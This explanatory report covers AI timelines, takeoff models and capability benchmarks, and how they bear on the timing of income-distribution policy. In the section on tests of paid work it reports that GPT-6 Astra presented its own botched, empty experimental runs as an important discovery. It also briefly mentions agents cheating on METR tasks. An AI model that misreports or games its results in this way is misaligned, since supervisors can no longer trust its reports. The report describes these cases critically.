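# AI timelines, takeoff forecasts and the timing of economic distribution policy

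## What is being forecast, and how the claims fit together

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level of ability. Takeoff forecasts concern how quickly AI will then go from automating AI research to far exceeding people at cognitive work. Both bear on economic policy because some forecasters expect AI to become able to do most paid work within years, and most households live mainly on wages. If machines could do most work more cheaply than people, a society would have to decide, deliberately or by default, who receives the income that work used to bring. The dispute over timing is whether to decide this now, while the forecasts are uncertain, or later, when the effects are visible but perhaps harder to change.

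The case for settling it soon rests on a chain of claims:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable.
2. They become good enough to do the research that improves AI.
3. AI progress therefore speeds up.
4. AI becomes able to do most paid work.
5. Firms and public bodies actually use it for that work.
6. Total output changes, and so does the division of income between workers and owners.
7. Governments have to respond, and a response takes time to build.

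The claims do not have to play out in strict order. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. If both kinds apply, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy (chip factories included), uses the extra chips to get smarter again, and the whole process takes decades. The scenario the post discusses, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), rejects the obstacle to progress on the grounds that smarter AI researchers would get more out of the chips they already have. On that view, claims 2 and 3 could play out inside a few companies before claim 5 has got very far.

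### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar milestone, but it is a poor one to forecast because people can disagree about whether a system qualifies. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at least met that definition. Others disagreed, including the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Part of the problem is that "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages.

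Forecasters who want a more precise milestone describe a choice a company would make or a test a machine would pass. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses several such milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the group's current wording for coding, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the test for expert-level AI. The broadest milestone below, full automation of labour, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers.

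| Milestone | Test | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Judgement about which research to pursue; every other job |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Work outside AI research |
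| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; given a large company's resources and three months, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Physical work |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | Anyone building or using those machines |

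A leaking roof shows how much these milestones differ. An Automated Coder might write all of an AI company's software but be unable to help with the roof. A TED-AI could find the leak from photographs, price the job and order the slates, but a person would still have to do the repair. Full automation of labour requires a machine that can do the repair for less than a roofer charges.

Even within one kind of work, the threshold matters a lot. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to a sector if all the people in it vanished. Farming has tractors and combine harvesters, yet without people its output would fall by 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago. A sector reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when machines can first keep it going alone, however badly, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing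 the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

The Automated Coder test is a parity test in this sense. A company could prefer its AI to its engineers and still lose a lot by dismissing them, so a headline that "AI has automated coding" might describe a firm that still employs all its engineers. Cotra's own definition of fully automated AI research is stricter, requiring that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

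### Being able to do a job and doing it

None of these tests requires that anyone outside the AI companies use the technology. Grace and colleagues told their respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." An AI might become able to run a hospital's payroll but not take over the work until six years later, when an old software contract has expired and somebody has agreed to be liable for mistakes.

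*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into products and everyday work. Productivity and employment change measurably only after that. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, and economists tend to forecast when its effects will be measurable. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

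Technical feasibility is easy to confuse with deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey question about full automation of labour as one that requires economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents to disregard it. In the survey, conducted in late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group about every *occupation*. The two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that it may be a framing effect, or that respondents asked about occupations were thinking of adoption despite the instructions.

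Results on GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI assembled with hundreds of experts, suggest that AI's ability can run ahead of its economic effect. *How close is AI to taking my job*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, matched industry professionals on those tasks while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption is one possible reason. Epoch AI emphasizes another, which is that the tasks leave out much of what a real job involves. If so, the score overstates capability, and the gap between ability and use is smaller than it looks.

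### Date, speed and size

The question "When will AI transform the economy?" combines at least three questions, and a person can hold an extreme view on one and a moderate view on the others.

The date of a milestone is separate from the speed of takeoff after it. Two hypothetical forecasters could both expect TED-AI in 2038, while one expects an Automated Coder in 2028, followed by a slow decade, and the other expects it in 2037. A finance ministry would have ten years to watch software jobs change and try out responses in the first case, but only about one annual budget cycle in the second. Some forecasting models deal only with the date, including the one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model treats writing code and having good research judgement as a single skill, so its author does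 not use it to forecast what happens after AI has taken over the research.

The size of the economic effect is a separate question. Two economists could agree on the date of TED-AI and the speed of takeoff but still disagree about whether the economy would grow by 3% or 30% a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues separated these questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by asking people for economic forecasts under fixed assumptions about what AI could do.

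Some basic economic terms are needed here. Production turns inputs into output. The inputs are labour, which is human work, and capital, which covers the machines, buildings, software and computers that people own and use to make things. Economists often write this as

Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and F describes how the two combine. The multiplier A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given combination of labour and capital yields. A bakery that gets more loaves from the same bakers and the same ovens, because somebody has drawn up a better schedule, has raised its TFP.

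The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes, broadly, to the owners of capital. A data centre full of AI systems counts as capital even if it does office work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has an income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, so workers receive 60. AI then raises income to 150 while the labour share drops to 36%. Workers now receive 54, a tenth less than before, even though the economy has grown by half. If the share had dropped only to 50%, they would have received 75, more than before. Because growth alone doesn't determine wages, anyone designing distribution policy needs forecasts of both.

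### What a forecast year means

A forecaster who names a year is usually summarizing a probability distribution over all the dates when something might happen, including the possibility that it never does. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. For AI milestones, the median is often later than the mode, because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen long after the most likely year.

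In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses a probability distribution for the arrival of TED-AI published by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and a well-known proponent of short timelines. Its mode was 2028, yet it gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. Its median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean between three and five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's. For planning, Ord advises taking the whole range seriously and not picking whichever credible date is most convenient.

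The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' mode when they published it, and their medians were later. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The project criticized this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the comparison implied.

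They have since moved sharply the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, individually put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Comparing these estimates with the survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 gives some idea of how widely forecasts vary, though the milestones differ and the survey is three years old.

The November figure is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by a substantial amount. The group had been vague about this until August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that their documentation implied they were allowing for such slowdowns, while some of them had been assuming there would be none. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to separately estimate how governments and companies will behave.

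### Why a chain of likely steps can be unlikely

Each claim in a chain can be probable and the whole chain improbable. Imagine four steps, each with an invented probability of 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all four happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. A vivid scenario hides this well, because every added detail makes the story easier to picture and also gives it one more way to be wrong.

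Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful for AI because the steps may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all four succeed is about 81% if progress is easy and 18% if it is hard, which averages to about 50%.

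In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, the date and speed of takeoff are also correlated. The feedback from AI progress to further AI research was at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. So evidence about the date is also evidence about the speed, and vice versa, though they are separate questions. One step in the chain can also reduce the chance of a later one. For example, a sudden jump in capability might frighten a government into restricting AI, which would make rapid adoption less likely.

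It is safer to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply those probabilities. It also helps to check whether the conclusion depends on every step. Even if AI research never speeds itself up, AI might still become able to do most paid work, though later and with more warning, and the labour share could still fall. So governments could one day need a new distribution policy even if claims 2 and 3 are false, but they would need to have it ready before a takeoff only if those claims are true.

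## How progress in AI capability is measured

Tracking AI progress requires a measure that still works as systems improve. Most benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare models, become useless once the best models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale meant to outlast any single test, and both scales show fast progress. Other researchers test AI systems on the kind of work people are paid to do, and the strongest models still fail much of the time.

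### METR's time horizon

METR expresses an AI's ability as a length of time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
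2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that it can use over many steps, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
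4. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons of many models against their release dates and estimates how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log T − a))

where p is the chance of success, T is the task's length in human time, a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% where b × log T equals a. For step 6, a horizon that grows from one hour to eight hours in a year has doubled three times, or once every four months.

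METR's first measurements ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 (2025), according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the study. That is almost twelve doublings in about six years, and the fit across all models gave one doubling roughly every seven months. METR found that an exponential curve matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The growth could still follow an S-shaped curve in the long run, but it has shown no sign of slowing, so nobody can estimate where it would level off.

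Version 1.1 of the test, from early 2026, added longer tasks, dropped some flawed ones and made recent progress look faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post's author expects slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. In February 2026, Epoch AI used a more cautious figure of two doublings a year.

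Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these horizons from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

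Opus 4.6 has about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2 at a 50% success rate, but almost the same horizon at 80%. Someone deciding which jobs to delegate without checking the results would care more about the 80% figure, and might see hardly any progress between the two models. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and small changes in the data move the crossing point a long way. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's page had logged no further update by October, so it is little help in ranking the strongest models of late 2026. Longer tasks would help,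 but METR would have to pay professionals to spend days on each one.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task also counts as long only if its steps depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could each take one.

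A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too clean. People can start them without knowing the project, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, half-remembered decisions and unwritten standards. METR accepts this. It compares its horizons to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. Code can also pass automated tests and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, because they were of poor quality or broke conventions.

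Such problems might affect the length of the time horizon more than its growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizons. For visual computer use, where the AI looks at a screen and clicks on things, Epoch AI cites horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones but growing about as fast. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, so at two doublings a year visual computer use would be three years behind. This argument holds only if messy work follows the same trend, which is harder to check because messy work is hard to score.

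### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has to build its own tasks and time people on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses tests that already exist. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. The method is like the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once, on the assumption that

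expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

On a hypothetical benchmark where each ten-point gain on the capability index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, a model starting at 20% would rise to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. The three gains are equal on the index, but the last adds the least to the benchmark score. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore provides little information, so Epoch AI needs harder ones to place the newest models.

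The scale's unit is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A model at 174 isn't 16% more capable than one at 150, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A point also doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work that AI can do.

The scale does allow rates of progress to be compared. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Linear growth on this scale is compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizons, because METR's curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so equal steps in ability multiply the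 horizon by the same factor.

In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, stood at about 168 that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the prediction interval. This suggests faster progress, but it would take several more releases to show that the trend line has become steeper.

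A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the OpenAI model 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall and three points ahead in software engineering. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 169 and 166 for the same two models in *The Epoch Brief*. Estimates can evidently move by two or three points after a release, or about two months of progress, so small differences deserve little weight.

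The index also has the faults of the benchmarks in it. Developers sometimes train models for particular tests, and test designers favour questions that are easy to mark. If these practices raise scores without making models more useful, they raise the index too.

### Tests of paid work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks, which professionals in dozens of occupations supplied from their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. This avoids automatic grading, but it hasn't prevented saturation. GPT-5.2 matched the experts, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. A test like this can show that a model writes a good report from a clear brief, but not whether the model would have worked out what the report was for.

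Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to the choice of occupations. They argue that a test of the strongest models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, since many tasks are not worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for a company choosing a model, but it is less suitable for estimating effects on wages, because most people work in fields that GDPx omits or barely covers.

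The Remote Labor Index is much harder for AI. It consists of complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis, and people judge whether the finished work would be acceptable. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Fable 5 had not finished every project, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the missing ones.

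The best success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, to 16%, but the best model still failed about five projects in six. Some failures are easy to miss. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the building, but its 3D model was flawed. The projects lean heavily towards design and media, so 16% isn't an estimate of how much remote work AI could take over.

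Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, roughly the background information a new hire would get, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee.

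Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important discovery about the models. A supervisor who did not know the experiment well might have believed it.

The score also tends to understate progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If solved tasks keep being removed, the average score can stay flat while AI takes over more of the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and again none met the standard. The trial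 is small and covers one unusual employer, though that employer has no obvious reason to overrate the models.

The tests also define success differently. Suppose an AI draws up plans for a kitchen that meet 19 of 20 requirements, but puts the oven where its door cannot open. The plan might score 95% on a checklist. A client would reject it, so it would score zero in a test of finished projects. It might still win a blind comparison if the human designer made a worse mistake. This is one reason AI can match professionals on GDPval but fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

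### When longer tasks are only slightly harder

METR's approach assumes that task length is a good guide to difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on a much wider range of work and found that length and difficulty were only weakly related. They took text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those where a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. People with experience of the job then rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would find the answer just good enough to use without edits.

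The preliminary results cover more than 17,000 ratings on over 3,000 tasks. At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer reduced success by only about 8 percentage points, while METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%, over a roughly tenfold increase in length. Mertens and colleagues detected no effect of length in about three quarters of the job families they examined.

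They suggest that the slope may depend on how many steps have to be done in order. One early mistake can make a program fail, and longer programs offer more chances to make one, whereas a longer memo may just have more paragraphs. Part of the flatness could also come from the method, because raters estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates would blur any real relationship between length and success.

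A flat curve makes the time horizon very sensitive to small improvements. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, raising success from 50% to 52% on tasks of a given length would nearly double the horizon. With the slope for Opus 4.6, the same gain would lengthen it by only about 14%. Their data therefore imply that the horizon doubled every 3.8 months, even though success rates rose by just 8 to 11 percentage points a year. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% to 65%, while the length of task they could complete half the time grew from three or four hours to a week.

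Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different futures for workers. On a steep curve, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing nearly all tasks of one kind to completing nearly all of them. On a flat curve, which they call a rising tide, AI improves at many kinds of work together, and people have more warning. This broad improvement can still be fast. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed 80–95% of the time on most such tasks by 2029, and to take several more years to reach near-perfect results.

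That forecast uses the lowest standard of usable work. For a one-hour task, their fitted curves imply that about 63% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, but only about 28% were superior. They also call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power or improvement in algorithms might slow. The newest models in their data date from 2025, but the ECI had shown no such slowdown by November 2026. For work where mistakes are expensive, the last few percentage points of reliability matter most, and a time horizon measured at 50% success gives little idea of when AI will reach them.

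## From a measured trend to a date for automated coding

To turn METR's time horizon trend into a predicted year for the Automated Coder (AC), a forecaster has to estimate what time horizon that milestone corresponds to and whether progress will speed up or slow down before then.

Early forecasters estimated how much computation the human brain performs and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers matched it. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain. After accounting for more efficient algorithms, it gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

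Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model set the requirement in the same way, but added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI research. With Davidson's original inputs, the model gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating a few inputs moves the date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

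### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses benchmarks instead of the human brain as the reference point for its forecasts. Its AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, simulates the progress of a leading AI company from three main inputs: the company's computing power, its human researchers, and the work that its own AI systems do. Researchers and AI systems use computing power to run experiments, and the results improve the company's software. Each improvement takes more research than the last.

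The model combines better software and bigger training runs into a single quantity, effective compute. If a company trains an AI system with three times as much computation and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Each tenfold rise adds the same number of points to a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Capability in the model therefore depends on effective compute and not directly on the calendar. This is because, as Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates for many years, so progress should slow down if powerful AI doesn't arrive soon. Automated research would speed progress up, and a straight line drawn against release dates doesn't account for either change.

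The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. In the second, AI develops research taste, defined here as the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third stage goes from SAR to superintelligence, defined here as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

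Taste matters because chips are scarce. Even a company whose AI could write any program instantly would have to choose which experiments to run, and a poor choice could waste a month of computing time. The length of takeoff depends most on the setting for how fast AI's taste improves, which Kokotajlo put at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1 in April 2026. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to Lifland's comparison on the AI Futures Project's blog.

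Data supports only some of the model's settings, and the rest are the authors' intuitive guesses. Running the model many times with different values produces a spread of dates. Each author then adjusts the spread by hand to account for anything the model omits.

### Choosing the threshold

The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would be good enough to count as an AC. This required a guess about the horizon an AC would have. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was one year at an 80% success rate, and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland expected an AC to need higher reliability and longer tasks than Kokotajlo did, partly because the two forecasters measured task length differently when many people work on one task in parallel.

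This disagreement affects the AC date less than it seems to. Raising the threshold from one year to 125 years delayed the date by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model predicts a shorter delay because it usually assumes superexponential growth, in which each doubling is easier than the one before.

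If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

As the curve approaches that limit, even a very high threshold adds little time. The date depends much more on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential in December 2025 and left the other settings alone, the date for AC moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster growth of recent years, a doubling every four months, brought it back to 2030.

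In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, as Lifland and colleagues explain. One uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The model extends that relationship to a level of revenue that might correspond to an AC. Nobody knows what that level is, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells to customers instead of using for research. The group expects growth to slow, and assumed a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had recently grown at a rate of tenfold a year.

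The group prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, and an uplift of 2 means an engineer does two days' coding in one. The group finds it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have.

### The uplift calculation

The simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1), the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. The time until AC is then

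months to AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is the uplift today, U_AC is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the number of months that (uplift − 1) takes to double. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5 months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens to the date when one input changes.

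| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Months to AC | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |

The first three rows differ only in how useful they assume AI coding tools are today. The 4x figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04x figure is the bottom of the range in a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. Two people who agree about the future trend could still disagree about the date by two and a half years because they believe different measurements of the present.

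An error in estimating current uplift matters most when the uplift is small. Lowering the estimate from 4x to 2x adds eight months to the forecast, but lowering it from 2x to 1.04x adds 23, because the extra speed falls from 100% to 4% and needs more than four additional doublings to reach the target. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Better measurement of current uplift would therefore narrow the forecast more than further debate about what an AC would be like.

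The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that the extra speed doubled about every two months. The later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Staff may well exaggerate their gains, but exaggeration by a constant factor would not change the doubling time. If they always reported four times the true gain, the real extra speed would have risen from about 6% to 75%, still a twelvefold increase. Exaggeration that grew as the tools became more exciting would make the doubling time look shorter than it was. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

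In the full model, uplift grows faster near the milestone, as AI takes over the last coding tasks that people still do better. Its growth rate also responds to changes in computing power and staff.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but the agreement is fairly weak evidence because the same people chose the settings for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing its settings. The methods also share one projection of effective compute, so an error there would move all three dates together.

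### The dispute over curve-fitting

The best-known criticism is of the simpler model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. That model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC. Two months later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and objected mainly to its superexponential curve, which had a weight of about 45%.

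According to titotal's analysis, the curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, whatever the AI's current ability. One reader tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points that matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of only a few months.

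In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and admitted that a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research had made a nine-month difference to the forecast. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

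The group kept the curve and concluded that it deserved more weight. It argues that AI will eventually do better than people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. The group also argues that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can complete a 1,000-year project needs few new skills for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require many.

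These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland told AXRP that setting the curve's shape was one of the method's biggest limitations and relied mainly on Lifland's intuitions about how much harder one task length is than another. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay replying to titotal, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

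Another physicist made a different objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. Chess computers surpassed people long ago and have kept improving without ever becoming infinitely good. On this view, the time horizon could keep growing exponentially, and AI would become a superhuman coder at a horizon of perhaps one month. Kokotajlo replied that the position was reasonable and that users could enter it into the model. Somebody who rejects the superexponential curve could still expect an early date, because a lower threshold can offset the delay from slower growth.

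titotal's broader advice was not to base life decisions on such models, and to favour plans that would survive being badly wrong about AI. The group answered that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a high cost now for a benefit spread over decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. This is a good argument for making a forecast, though it doesn't show that a forecast with more settings is more accurate.

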